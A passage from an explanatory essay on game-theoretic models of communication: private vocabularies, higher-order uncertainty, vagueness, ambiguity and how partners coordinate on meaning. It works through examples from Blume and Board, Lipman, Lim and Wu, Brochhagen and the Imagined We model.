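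where *p* is the probability that she knows both. If half of all applicants know "proficient", the threshold is 0.618 instead of 0.5. Rayco responds to "competent" with a job of difficulty 0.427. That is a compromise between 0.309, which would be right if it knew that Sally had both words, and 0.5, which would be right if it knew that she had only one. The compromise also explains why Sally raises her threshold. At an ability of 0.55, she is closer to 0.427 than to the 0.809 that "proficient" would get her.

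Lewis observed that a simple signal can be read either as a statement about the world or as an instruction. Blume and Board argue that private vocabularies can blur both readings. Rayco would respond differently to "competent" if it knew Sally's vocabulary, so the word no longer has a definite meaning as a statement about her ability. If she also doesn't know how much Rayco knows about her vocabulary, she can't tell which job the word will get her. This blurred usage is still the best use Sally and Rayco can make of the words, given what they don't know.

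### What each further doubt costs

Sally may know both words, and Rayco may know that she does, without Sally knowing that Rayco knows. This is higher-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what the other person knows rather than about the vocabulary itself. Blume and Board analyze a case with five equally likely states.

In state 1, Sally knows only "competent". In state 2, she knows both words, but Rayco can't rule out state 1. In state 3, Rayco knows that Sally knows both, but she can't rule out state 2. In state 4, she knows that Rayco knows, but Rayco can't rule out state 3. In state 5, Rayco knows that she knows this, but she can't rule out state 4. Their knowledge improves from one state to the next, but it never becomes common knowledge that Sally knows both words. Blume and Board calculate the threshold above which Sally says "proficient" and the jobs that Rayco gives her.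 The expected losses in the last column follow from their figures.

| State | Sally's threshold | Job for "competent" | Job for "proficient" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.420 | none | 0.0897 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.420 | 0.774 | 0.0331 |
| 3 | 0.549 | 0.265 | 0.764 | 0.0215 |
| 4 | 0.510 | 0.265 | 0.764 | 0.0210 |
| 5 | 0.510 | 0.255 | 0.755 | 0.0209 |

If both words were common knowledge, the loss would be 0.0208. Sally and Rayco never quite reach this, because some doubt remains at every level and keeps her threshold above 0.5. But the doubt soon has little effect. In state 2, two words achieve 80% of their maximum possible improvement over silence. In state 3, where Rayco knows her vocabulary and only she is unsure of that, they achieve 99%.

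The loss averages 0.0372 over the five states. It would average 0.0333 if Sally's vocabulary were common knowledge in every state, including the one where she has a single word. States 1 and 2, in which Rayco doesn't know her vocabulary, account for about 96% of the difference. If Sally ignored the question of who knows what and divided the range at 0.5 whenever she knew both words, the average loss would be 0.0375, provided Rayco responded as well as it could. Reasoning about who knows what therefore reduces the loss by less than 1%.

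### The customer who wants a saw

Higher-order doubts can have a more persistent effect on how people use words. In another of Blume and Board's examples, a customer enters a hardware store looking for a bow saw, a hacksaw or general information about saws, each with equal probability. The clerk can show her the full selection, bring out both saws, or bring out just one. The customer and the clerk have the same payoffs.

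| Customer wants | Full selection | Both saws | Hacksaw only | Bow saw only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bow saw | 7 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| A hacksaw | 7 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Information | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every customer can say "I am looking for a saw", but only some know the expression "bow saw". If the clerk and customer had common knowledge that the customer knew both expressions, only someone who wanted a bow saw would ask for one. The clerk would bring a hacksaw to anyone who just asked for a saw, and the average payoff would be 26/3, or about 8.67.

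Now suppose most customers don't know "bow saw". When the clerk hears "a saw" from someone whose vocabulary he doesn't know, he does best to show the full selection. A customer who knows both expressions but suspects that the clerk doesn't know this would get a payoff of only 7 by saying "a saw" when she wanted a hacksaw. She does better to ask for a bow saw, as long as the clerk understands that she may want either tool and brings out both. The average payoff is then 25/3, or about 8.33, compared with 7 if nobody said anything.

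The clerk may have heard the customer say "bow saw" on an earlier visit. She may remember that visit but not know whether he does, or he may remember it but not know whether she does, because she didn't greet him. In this example, such extra knowledge doesn't bring the words closer to their ordinary use. If the clerk knows the customer's vocabulary but thinks she is probably unsure that he does, he expects her to talk as an unsure customer would and responds accordingly. She then has a reason to talk that way even when she is sure he knows it. However many levels of knowledge they reach, customers who want hacksaws keep asking for bow saws.

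But the average loss is still small, because these customers are rare. If 90% of customers know only "saw", the average over all customers is about 7.13, compared with 7.17 if each customer's vocabulary were common knowledge. Blume and Board prove more generally that in any common-interest game, the best equilibrium does almost as well as it would with common knowledge of the language, if the receiver is very likely to guess the sender's vocabulary correctly. This holds whatever the sender and receiver believe about each other's beliefs.

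To prove this, suppose the sender always uses her words in the way that would be best if her vocabulary were common knowledge, and the receiver interprets them as though his best guess about her vocabulary were right. This plan fails only when his guess is wrong, which is rare. The best plan available to them does at least as well. Since they have the same payoffs, neither can gain by departing from that best plan, so it is an equilibrium.

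A large enough vocabulary can remove the remaining loss. *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games* (Blume, 2018) shows that having just enough messages to convey everything relevant may not achieve the best outcome in every case, even if both players know that there are enough. Some equilibrium does achieve it under a "rich language" condition, which requires the sender to have many messages relative to the number of states of knowledge she thinks the receiver believes she could be in.

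Spare words help because people with different vocabularies no longer have to use the same word for different things. Suppose Sally also knew the word "beginner" in states 2 to 5. She could say "beginner" below 0.5 and "proficient" above it, and leave "competent" to applicants who know no other word. Rayco would never have to wonder why she chose a word, and the loss in those four states would fall to 0.0208. Three words with clear meanings could have divided the range more finely, though, and reduced the loss to 0.0093.

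Sally could also tell Rayco which words she knows. Blume and Board accept that one extra message would be enough in the hardware store, but with a larger vocabulary this would take longer and leave less time to talk about saws.

### When the speaker would gain from being believed

The answer changes when interests differ even slightly. Suppose a market is equally likely to be good or bad, and a founder knows which but her backer doesn't. She tells him that it is good or bad, and then both decide at the same time whether to invest. The payoffs come from Blume and Board, but the labels are new. In each cell, the founder's payoff comes first.

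| Market and founder's choice | Backer invests | Backer holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Good market, founder invests | 3, 3 | −10, 2 |
| Good market, founder holds back | 2, −10 | 1, 1 |
| Bad market, founder invests | −10, −10 | −10, −9 |
| Bad market, founder holds back | −9, −10 | 1, 1 |

Both most want to invest together in a good market and to hold back in a bad one. If they have common knowledge that the founder can say either thing, there is an equilibrium in which she tells the truth and they act on it, so each gets 2 on average.

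But some founders call every market good and others call every market bad, so they effectively have only one message. Suppose this founder can say both, but the backer doesn't know it. He thinks her words are probably uninformative, so he holds back. Now suppose he does know it, but she thinks he probably doesn't. She expects him to hold back, so she holds back too, to avoid losing 10. Even while holding back, she would get 2 instead of 1 if he invested in a good market, so she would send any message that could persuade him. The backer can work this out, so he ignores what she says if he thinks she is probably in that position. A founder who thinks he is probably ignoring her then has the same reason to hold back, and the same reasoning applies at every further level. As long as each further level of knowledge is less likely than the one before it, they never invest and each gets 1, even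 if they have a thousand levels of knowledge that she can say both things.

A small conflict causes this. The founder gains one unit if the backer invests in a good market while she holds back. The generals have no such temptation, because a general who stays in camp gets 0 whatever the other one does. With payoffs like theirs, Blume and Board find an equilibrium in which messages become useful again after the first few levels of doubt. The sender can save the message "good" for when she means to attack, since she gains nothing by sending it at other times.

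The generals in the email game failed with the same kind of payoffs, but their situation differs in at least two ways. Their emails are sent automatically, so the first general can't reserve a message for when she has decided to attack. The generals are also uncertain about the conditions rather than the language.

The email game doesn't contradict the result for common interests either, because the generals' interests aren't fully common. If one attacks alone, he loses 3 while the one in camp loses nothing. If both instead lost 3 whenever either attacked alone, the first general, having had no reply, would still expect −0.51 from attacking, provided the second attacks whenever her email arrives. But she would now expect 0.4975 × (−3), or −1.49, from staying in camp, because he may have received her email and be attacking. She would therefore do better to attack, and the sensible rule of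 acting on the first email would be an equilibrium.

An imperfectly shared language can even help when interests conflict. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) shows that limits on what players can say and understand make new equilibria possible in the game of Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way.

### Receivers who stop listening

Blume and Board's reassuring result is about the best equilibrium, which people may not find. Blume, Noussair and Ye (2024), in *Fragile meaning*, tested this in a laboratory sender-receiver game. Some messages had obvious literal meanings, but the players couldn't be certain that the sender had them available. The sender and receiver agreed about the best action in every state, and using the messages literally was an equilibrium that paid each of them at least as much as any other. Even so, their behaviour was closer to a pooling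 equilibrium, in which the sender's message doesn't depend on what she knows and the receiver ignores it.

The effect was stronger when the action receivers take when they ignore the message was best for a wider range of beliefs. The original game between Sally and Rayco suggests a possible reason. Rayco should choose the undemanding job unless it is more than 75% sure that Sally's ability is high, because placing her correctly is worth three times as much to it if her ability is low than if it is high. Suppose there is a 20% chance that "my ability is high" is all an applicant knows how to say. On hearing this message, Rayco should be 83% sure that her ability is high and act on the message. But if it overestimated that chance as 40%, it would be only 71% sure and would ignore the message. If both correct placements were worth the same, Rayco would need to be only 50% sure, and this overestimate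 wouldn't change its decision.

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) discusses the recurring finding of overcommunication, in which senders reveal more than theory predicts even though they have a motive to mislead. In a standard experiment of this kind, everyone knows which messages the sender can use. People may be too willing to trust a speaker who has a motive to mislead, but give up too quickly on one who might lack the right words.

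The players in *Fragile meaning* were right to have doubts, but they were wrong to let those doubts outweigh the benefit of listening. Blume and Board's theorem still describes what they could achieve, but it doesn't help them achieve it, because ignoring the messages is also an equilibrium.

### Same words, different readings

Unlike Sally, who might lack a word, Ann and Bob both have the word "blue" but draw its boundary in different places. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) examines what such people can know about each other. It starts from a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. If two people begin with the same beliefs and then learn different things, they can't have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to the same event. In Aumann's phrase, they can't agree to disagree. This is awkward for economists because people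 who trade shares seem to agree to disagree about what the shares are worth.

Halpern and Kets show that the theorem fails if the two people interpret their words differently. Ann and Bob can look at the same turquoise book and have common knowledge that she considers it blue and he doesn't. Neither has any hidden information that would change the other's mind.

There is a limit to this disagreement, however. If two people with the same initial beliefs would classify at most 10% of cases differently, weighted by probability, they can't have common knowledge that their probabilities differ by more than 10 percentage points. Ann and Bob disagree about 100 of her 1,000 books. If someone picks a book at random, Ann gives it a 25% chance of being blue and Bob gives it 30%, which is within the limit. If they had common knowledge of a gap larger than 10 points, they would have to differ about something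 besides the word.

Even people who interpret every word the same way need to know who has heard what. In another of Halpern and Kets's examples, it is equally likely that two colleagues both receive a memo, that only the first does, or that only the second does. If both have received it, each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other has. Their beliefs are sure to match only if the memo is public, so that everyone believes that everyone received it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on.

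The people in these examples are aware of what they don't know, but the danger may be greatest for people who aren't. Crescenzi gives an example that fits Ann and Bob's walk. Suppose they agree to meet in the park unless the temperature is "extreme", and at a café if it is. Half of their days are at 20 °C and half at 32 °C. As before, only Ann considers 32 °C extreme, but now each assumes that the other reads the word as they do. They meet in the park at 20 °C, but at 32 °C she waits at the café while he waits in the park.

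Ann and Bob were each certain that their plan would work, but it works only half of the time. Sally and Rayco had well-founded doubts about each other's knowledge, yet they lost almost nothing once Rayco knew her vocabulary. Ann and Bob did worse because they had a false belief about the language itself, and their confidence could not make up for that. Beliefs like theirs may be common, since Martí and colleagues found that people greatly overestimate how many others share their version of a concept. If Ann had suspected that Bob might be hardier than she was, she could have asked him before she left home whether 32 °C counted.

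## Can vague or ambiguous words work better than precise ones?

Ann and Bob would not have missed each other at 32 °C if they had agreed on "above 30 °C" instead of "extreme". The number is no harder to say, yet people keep using words such as "extreme", "tall" and "soon", which suggests that vagueness has some use. The economist Barton Lipman tried to find out what that use is in *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025). His abstract still consists of the words "I don't know", though he wrote the first version of the paper in 1999.

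He was able to show that the obvious answers don't work when speaker and listener are rational and want the same thing, because some precise language then always works at least as well as any other. "Over six feet" is precise in this sense because it picks out a definite set of people, although it leaves their exact heights open.

### Finding a stranger at the airport

In Lipman's example, a speaker describes Mr X to a driver who has to pick him up at the airport. The driver can compare people's heights but can't measure them, and he may approach only one person. Suppose two other people are waiting, and each person's height is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (the shortest possible) to 1 (the tallest). If the speaker says nothing about Mr X, the driver finds him one time in three.

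If she has two words, she does best to say "tall" when Mr X is above the median height and "short" when he is below it. The driver then approaches the tallest or shortest person accordingly. A man of height *h* is taller than both of the others with probability *h*², and averaging over all heights gives a success rate of 7/12, or 58.3%.

Now suppose she uses "tall" with no fixed boundary, as people do. She calls a man of height 0.3 tall 30% of the time and a man of height 0.8 tall 80% of the time. The driver's best strategy is still to approach the tallest person when he hears "tall", but his success rate falls to 50%.

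This speaker behaves exactly like someone who picks a cut-off at random each time and then applies it strictly. Her 50% is the average of the success rates for all those cut-offs, and an average can't be higher than the best of them. At least one fixed cut-off must therefore do as well as the blurred word, and here the cut-off at 0.5 does better. The same reasoning applies to a driver who chooses at random. Once the pair have found the best combination of fixed rules, neither has a reason to change, because their payoffs are identical and a change that helped one would make a better combination for both.

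Some sharp rules work poorly, though. Lipman describes another stable pattern for the same three people, in which the speaker uses one word for middle heights (0.21 to 0.79) and the other for both extremes. When the driver hears the word for extremes, he can only guess between the tallest person and the shortest, and he and the speaker succeed about 43% of the time.

Lipman answers several objections. If the speaker only glimpsed Mr X and isn't sure how tall he is, she can still apply a sharp rule to her own belief, such as saying "tall" whenever she thinks he is probably above the median. "Tall" means different things for newborns and basketball players, but a precise definition could vary too, with a line at 15 inches for newborns and 6 foot 10 for the players. Newcomers who learn a word from examples may never find its exact boundary, though for height they could consult a dictionary and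 a tape measure. Lipman grants that this answer works less well for a word like "nice". And if the speaker's cut-off depends on something irrelevant that the driver can't see, such as where she grew up, the two of them would do at least as well if she ignored it. Parikh's Ann and Bob were in that situation, and their different boundaries for "blue" added 75 books to his search.

In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) compare Lipman's result with an account in which vague words can be strictly more informative than precise ones. Lipman replies that this account assumes a speaker finds it harder to report her probabilities than to use the vague word. If she could just as easily report how likely she thinks each height is, a sharp rule about those probabilities would do at least as well as the vague word.

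He doesn't deny that it is harder. He thinks people often have no exact probabilities to report because their view of the world is vague, and he knows of no model that captures this. He also mentions contracts that require "all due speed" because the parties can't list every circumstance that might arise. A manager who writes "tidy up" without having read the whole report is in much the same position, because she can't draw the best boundary around cases she hasn't thought of. The theorem assumes that she can, so it doesn't apply to her. But her vague word is useful only if the assistant judges such cases roughly as she would have.

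### A boundary that moves

*Vague language and context dependence* (Lim and Wu, 2023) keeps Lipman's rational players but widens the notion of vagueness. In one example, a conference speaker asks an audience member how his talk was. She says "It was interesting" if she liked it or is in a hurry, and offers suggestions only if she has both doubts and time. Her rule is exact, so her language is precise in Lipman's sense, but the speaker can't tell from "interesting" whether she liked the talk.

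Lim and Wu call such a language *literally vague*. Its words describe one feature of the situation, here her opinion, but the boundary between them depends on something else, here her schedule. The applicant in *Language Barriers* who calls herself "competent", perhaps because she lacks the word "proficient", also uses language this way.

A word can convey more when its boundary shifts than when it stays fixed. Suppose Alice and Bob interview a job candidate. Alice scores the candidate's ability, A, and Bob scores the candidate's personality, B. Each score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the right decision is to hire if A + B is at least 100. Alice tells Bob whether A is high or low. Bob then tells Charlie whether B is high or low. Charlie, who hears only from Bob, makes the decision.

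If Bob always draws the line at 50, Charlie hires when he hears "high" and is wrong 25% of the time. Half of these errors are hires when A is too low to bring the total to 100, and the other half are rejections when A is high enough. Hearing Alice's report as well wouldn't help if she also draws the line at 50. Charlie would know whether the total reaches 100 when the two reports match, but they differ half of the time, and the total is then equally likely to be above or below 100.

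Bob can do better by using what Alice told him. If she said "high", A is 75 on average, so he should call B "high" if it is at least 25. If she said "low", A is 25 on average, so he should call B "high" only if it is at least 75. Charlie still hires whenever he hears "high", but he is wrong only 12.5% of the time. The remaining mistakes are near misses, such as hiring a candidate who scores 60 and 30.

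Bob now calls a personality score of 60 "high" after one of Alice's reports and "low" after the other. Someone who only wanted to know B would find his words less useful than before, but Charlie needs to know about the total. This doesn't contradict Lipman's theorem, because Bob's rule is exact when the situation includes Alice's report.

Lim and Wu show that such cases are common. Suppose there are two words and two possible actions, and the right action depends on a feature and a context that can each take two values. Their formula implies that at least 62.5% of the possible patterns of right actions call for a literally vague language. If the feature and the context can each take three values, the figure is 97%.

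To test whether people can do this, Lim and Wu ran the game with 138 students in Hong Kong. Each group of three played 21 rounds with the same partners, and everyone in the group earned money when the last player chose correctly. In some sessions, Charlie could also hear Alice. In others, Bob gave instructions instead of describing B. Lim and Wu also ran a harder game with three actions, in which the middle action was right for totals between 80 and 120.

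| Version of the game | Fixed line at 50 | Best moving line | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, Charlie hears Bob | 75% | 87.5% | 83.6% |
| Two actions, Charlie hears both | 75% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Two actions, Bob gives instructions | 75% | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Three actions, Charlie hears Bob | 55% | 63.5% | 54.2% |
| Three actions, Charlie hears both | 78% | 78.5% | 73.8% |
| Three actions, Bob gives instructions | 55% | 63.5% | 51.2% |

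With two actions, the students did better than a fixed line would allow, though the evidence was weaker when Charlie heard both speakers. They had no such advantage with three actions, and Charlie's choices were much of the problem. When he heard only Bob, he should never have chosen the middle action, but students in his role chose it between 24% and 43% of the time, depending on the message. If they had played optimally, success would have risen to 58.3% with descriptions and 56.0% with instructions.

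A listener who doesn't realise that the line moves can lose much of the benefit. Suppose Charlie hears both reports in the two-action game and tosses a coin whenever they disagree, as he reasonably might if he thought both lines were at 50. If Bob's line in fact moves, Charlie would be right 81.25% of the time instead of 87.5%.

The sessions with instructions also limit the experiment's support for vagueness. Bob's shifting "high" beats a fixed "high", but it is a roundabout way of saying "hire", and saying "hire" directly worked about equally well. A shifting boundary helps only if the speaker has no words for the decision itself or for the context that affects it.

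### One short word for two things

Bob uses the same word for different scores because his vocabulary is limited. People also use ambiguous words when they have clearer ones, such as "bat" instead of "baseball bat". Piantadosi and colleagues argued in 2012 that this is efficient. If the hearer can infer the likely meaning from context, the speaker doesn't need to spell it out, and the language can reuse words that are easy to produce.

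Brochhagen's *Signaling Under Uncertainty* gives a model for calculating when an ambiguous word works better than a precise one. A speaker wants to convey one of two things. She has a clear word for each, which takes 0.4 units of effort, and a short word that could mean either, which takes 0.1. Being understood is worth 1 unit. After subtracting effort, a clear word always gives her 0.6, while the ambiguous word gives her 0.9 if she is understood and −0.1 if she isn't. She should use the ambiguous word if the chance of being understood is above 70%.

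Suppose that 90% of the bats people mention at a zoo are animals. A speaker who says "bat" for the animal and "baseball bat" for the other kind averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87, provided her hearers know what to expect. A precise language could do just as well at the zoo by reserving "bat" for the animal. But at a baseball ground, where the proportions are reversed, its speakers would average only 0.63, while speakers who changed the meaning of "bat" with the place would average 0.87 again. Brochhagen points out that ambiguity can have this advantage only if people use the language in more than one context.

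Earlier versions of the argument assumed that speaker and hearer share expectations about what is likely to come up. Brochhagen requires only that the speaker have an accurate idea of what the hearer expects, even if she expects something else. To see how she might get one, Brochhagen simulated 10,000 pairs who started with random expectations and talked 50 times in the same setting. Each success made the topic more prominent in both partners' minds, and each failure made it less so. The speaker also revised her beliefs about the hearer based on whether he understood her. The table shows the speakers' average payoffs at the end, first for those who learned only from the hearer's responses and then for those who also assumed that he was adapting to the setting.

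| Share of the commoner topic | Clear words only | Learning from responses | Also assuming he adapts | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On the first attempt, the average payoff was about 0.57, so strangers would have done better to stick to clear words. Later the short word became worthwhile, especially where one topic dominated. But some of the more cautious speakers never benefited, because they failed early on or were too unsure of the hearer to try the short word, and so never found out that it would have worked. Speakers who assumed that the hearer was adapting avoided this problem, but when both topics were equally common they took too many risks and ended up with a payoff below 0.60.

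Real speakers don't always notice when context no longer makes an ambiguous word clear. Brochhagen describes an experiment by Ferreira and colleagues in which people named pictured objects. They avoided the plain word "bat" when the display contained two baseball bats of different sizes. They avoided the word less when the display contained a baseball bat and the animal, although "bat" fits both of those too.

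### When clear words would not be believed

Lipman's theorem also depends on the speaker and listener wanting the same thing. If they don't, unclear speech can help both of them. For example, in a new version of the game between Sally and Rayco, Rayco has a third, middling job to offer. Sally's ability is again high or low with equal probability, and her payoff comes first in each cell.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Middling job | Undemanding job |
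|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 2.5 |

If Sally speaks clearly and Rayco believes her, admitting to low ability gets her the undemanding job, which is worth nothing to her, so she would rather claim high ability and get a payoff of 1. Rayco knows this, so it ignores what she says and gives every applicant the middling job, and each of them gets 2.

Now suppose Rayco hears the words "my ability is high" only half of the time, and otherwise can't distinguish them from a mumble. Sally makes the claim if her ability is high and mumbles if it is low. When Rayco hears the claim, it offers her the demanding job. When it doesn't, there is still a one in three chance that her ability is high, so its best choice is still to offer the middling job. A low-ability Sally has no reason to claim high ability, because she gets 2 by mumbling, whereas the claim would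 sometimes land her in the demanding job, where she gets only 1. On average, Sally and Rayco now get 2.25 each.

Better hearing would help them until Rayco caught the claim three times in four. Beyond that, a mumble would be such strong evidence of low ability that Rayco would give Sally the undemanding job, and she would again have a reason to lie. If she wanted the undemanding job when her ability was low, their interests would not conflict, and clear speech would be best for both.

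*Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) shows that language can reduce conflict and leave people better off when the same message isn't always interpreted the same way. It also finds that speakers often choose to be less precise than they could be, and that in stable equilibria they do this more when the conflict of interest is greater.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that vagueness can help. *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (Wood, 2022) tested a game in which the sender had a motive to mislead. When senders could choose imprecise messages as well as precise ones, they were more accurate overall and receivers trusted them more. Wood's model suggests that this happens especially when some senders are moderately honest. Such people may be unwilling to lie outright but comfortable saying something true but imprecise.

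Vagueness can also hide a conflict between listeners. In Agranov and Schotter's experiment in *Ignorance is bliss*, an announcer described the situation to players who all wanted to coordinate but would gain unequally from doing so. Vague or ambiguous announcements could help them coordinate by hiding the inequality, a tactic also familiar to managers and diplomats. This works only if the players can't find out the payoffs for themselves.

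### Different readings, different actions

Interpreting a message differently can help people when a task goes better if they don't all do the same thing. In the earlier cases, a misreading was harmful in itself, even where the possibility of one was useful. *Vagueness, Ambiguity, and the Cost of Mutual Understanding* (Erev, Wallsten and Neal, 1991) argues that vague language benefits groups in this way. In some social dilemmas, everyone gains if people's choices vary, but self-interested people who interpret the same information identically tend to make the same choice. In the paper's experiment, people communicated vaguely more often when doing so was good for the group.

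Suppose ten drivers have to cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and each route takes two minutes for every car on it. If a precise traffic report sends all ten to the tunnel, each crossing takes 20 minutes. If the report mentions only "heavy traffic" on the bridge, and each driver has a 50% chance of taking that as a reason to avoid it, the average crossing takes 11 minutes, compared with 10 if the drivers split evenly.

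However, a report that sent five named drivers to each route would achieve the even split without any vagueness. The drivers could also get down to 11 minutes by tossing coins. The vague report is useful only if nobody can assign the routes, the drivers wouldn't vary their choices on their own, and they interpret the report differently. If they all avoided the bridge because of the word "heavy", they would be back in the tunnel for 20 minutes.

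Game theorists call the more organised version of this *correlated equilibrium*. In the usual account, a mediator gives each player a private recommendation, and each player does best by following it if the others follow theirs. Crescenzi suggests that an ambiguous public statement can replace the mediator. When the central banker calls growth "sustained", each firm applies its own threshold for the word, so the public speech becomes something like a private message.

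Crescenzi's results are less favourable to ambiguity than this might suggest. If everyone interprets the language in the same way, any plan that all the players are willing to follow produces an ordinary correlated equilibrium. If they interpret it differently, the plan guarantees only a *subjective* one, in which each player does what seems best given her own beliefs about the others, which may be wrong. Ann and Bob's plan to meet at the café in "extreme" weather was of this kind. In one of Crescenzi's examples, correlated play raises two players' average payoffs from 1 to 1.5, but the gain comes from receiving different signals in a language that both interpret in the same way.

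### The physician and the lawyer

Blume gives a clearer example of people benefiting because they may not understand each other. Pam, a physician, and Leo, a lawyer, are playing Chicken, in which each can yield or insist. Pam's payoff is listed first.

| | Leo yields | Leo insists |
|---|---|---|
| Pam yields | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Pam insists | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

Pam and Leo would both do fairly well if both yielded, but a player who expects the other to yield does better by insisting. If they understand each other perfectly, the best they can do on equal terms is to choose at random who insists and who yields. Each says one of two words, chosen by a private coin toss. Two of the four combinations mean that Pam insists and Leo yields, and the other two mean the reverse. Neither can rig the result, because the other's word is random, and each gets an average payoff of 3.5.

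Now suppose Pam chooses between two medical terms and Leo between two legal ones, and each has a one in three chance of not understanding the other's terms. A player who doesn't understand can't tell whose turn it is to insist, and so yields. If it was that player's turn, both yield. Three outcomes are then equally likely: Pam alone insists, Leo alone insists, or both yield. Each player's average payoff is (5 + 2 + 4)/3, or about 3.67.

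The plan is stable because neither knows what the other has understood. If it is Leo's turn to insist and Pam understands this, the chance that he understands it too is two in three. Yielding gives her 2.67 on average and insisting only 1.67, so she yields. If she doesn't understand, she knows only that he will yield with probability two thirds. Yielding and insisting then both give her 3.33 on average, so she has no reason to depart from the plan.

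This plan works only if the chance of misunderstanding is at most one in three. If it were higher, Leo would yield more often, and a Pam who didn't understand him would do better to insist. Below that limit, their gain shrinks as misunderstanding becomes less likely, and disappears when they understand each other perfectly. Blume shows that language barriers can create new equilibria of this kind in any game with at least two strict equilibria (in which each player would lose by changing alone), though the new ones need not be better for the players. A mediator who gave private advice could produce all of these new equilibria without a language barrier.

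Pam and Leo's arrangement would also be hard to preserve. Under the plan, a player who understands the other's terms averages 3.83 and one who doesn't averages 3.33, so each has a reason to learn the other's vocabulary. If both did, and each knew the other had, their averages would return to 3.5.

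## How do people in conversation make loose words precise enough?

Pam and Leo benefited from misunderstanding each other because neither could find out what the other had understood. Most people working together want to find out, and in conversation they usually can. A hearer can work out what the speaker probably means from their situation and shared purpose. If that leaves too much doubt, either can check.

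### Guessing the same thing

According to the summary in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation have to cooperate by making each contribution fit the purpose of the exchange at that point. A hearer who assumes this can work out what a speaker means even when her words don't state it. Suppose the assistant asks when the manager needs the tidied report, and she answers, "The client flies in on Friday." She hasn't named a deadline, but her answer would be no help unless the report had to be ready by the time the client arrived, so the assistant treats the client's arrival as the deadline.

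The speaker and hearer also have to settle on the same interpretation, which is a coordination problem like that of Schelling's couple in the department store. Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, give the example of a phone call that gets cut off. If both people call back, or both wait, neither gets through. They can't discuss it, so each has to guess what the other expects. Schelling argued that people choose the option that stands out most, which game theorists call a focal point, because each can expect the other to choose it too. An option may stand out because they chose it last time. In some communities with unreliable phones, the convention is now that the original caller calls back.

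"Tidy up the report" works in the same way if the folder holds six reports but the manager and her assistant have just left a meeting about one of them. It fails if the assistant has spent all week on a different report and thinks of that one first.

People can even coordinate in this way on a signal that has no meaning of its own. In *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016), pairs played a game in which one player knew which boxes held something good and which held something harmful. That player could only mark boxes for a partner, who then decided which to open. The same mark meant "open this" in some rounds and "avoid this" in others, although the players had never agreed on either meaning.

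Suppose there are three boxes, the first player can mark only one, and both players know how many are safe. If one box is safe, the first player can mark it, and the partner will know which box to open. If two are safe, marking one of them would leave the partner unsure about the other, so it is better to mark the harmful one. The partner can follow the same reasoning to interpret the mark correctly. But this depends on both players knowing how many boxes are safe. If only one is safe and the partner thinks two are, he will avoid the safe box and open both harmful ones.

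### The Imagined We

*Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a computational model of this kind of reasoning, called the Imagined We. Each person imagines a single planner who directs both of them and whose view of the scene includes only what they both know. A signal is useful if it changes that shared view in a way that leads to the right action.

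The model's two simulated players, here called Ann and Bob, have to reach a target item on a grid. Both can see where everything is, but only Ann knows which item is the target. Both get 8 points if either reaches it, and both lose 1 point for each step either takes. Ann can walk to the target herself, give up and score 0, or send Bob a signal naming one colour or one shape. Sending a signal loses no points and gives Bob a turn. The distances in this example are invented.

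| Item | Steps from Ann | Steps from Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 2 | 6 |
| Red square | 7 | 3 |
| Green square | 9 | 6 |

Suppose the target is the red square. If Ann walks there herself, they score 8 − 7 = 1. If she says "red" and Bob takes the word literally, he has to choose between two red items. He is right half of the time, so their average score is

0.5 × (8 − 3) + 0.5 × (−6) = −0.5.

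Bob could also think about Ann's choice of words. If she had wanted the red circle, she could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. In a simple model of this reasoning, the red square becomes 60% likely and the average score rises to 0.6, which is still worse than if Ann walked there herself.

With the Imagined We, Bob first rules out the green square, because "red" isn't true of it. He then asks whom a planner directing both of them would send to each remaining item. The planner would send Ann to the red circle, which is only two steps from her, and Bob to the red square. If the target were the circle, Ann would already be walking there, so she must want him to go to the square. He does so, and they score 5.

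Ann can predict all of this before she speaks. In the model, she works out how likely each signal is to lead Bob to each action, and values the signal by its average result:

value of signal = Σ P(action | signal) × U(action, true target).

Here U is the reward, if any, minus a penalty for walking. The probability of each action combines how likely each target is, given the signal, with the joint plan for that target. Ann usually chooses the signal with the highest value. "Square" would also be true, but it would be a poor choice because the planner could send Bob to either square.

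Stacy and colleagues ran the model on grids with up to nine items, counting only rounds in which the best plan was for the receiver to fetch the target. They compared it with players who reasoned only about words when interpreting signals, and with players who reasoned only about who should fetch what. With six or more items, no signal could identify the target by its literal meaning alone.

| How players interpret signals | Share of the best possible score, nine items |
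|---|---|
| Choice of words only | 3.7% |
| Division of labour only | 19.4% |
| Imagined We | 71.5% |

Players can also reason about how their partner will reason about a signal, and so on. This generally improved scores, but less than the joint plan did. With six items, the simplest Imagined We players got 78% or 64% of the best possible score, depending on where a barrier stood, while the most sophisticated players who reasoned only about words got 50% or 45%. In both models, pairs did worst when the speaker reasoned deeply and the listener took words literally, so a speaker can do badly by overestimating how much her listener will work out.

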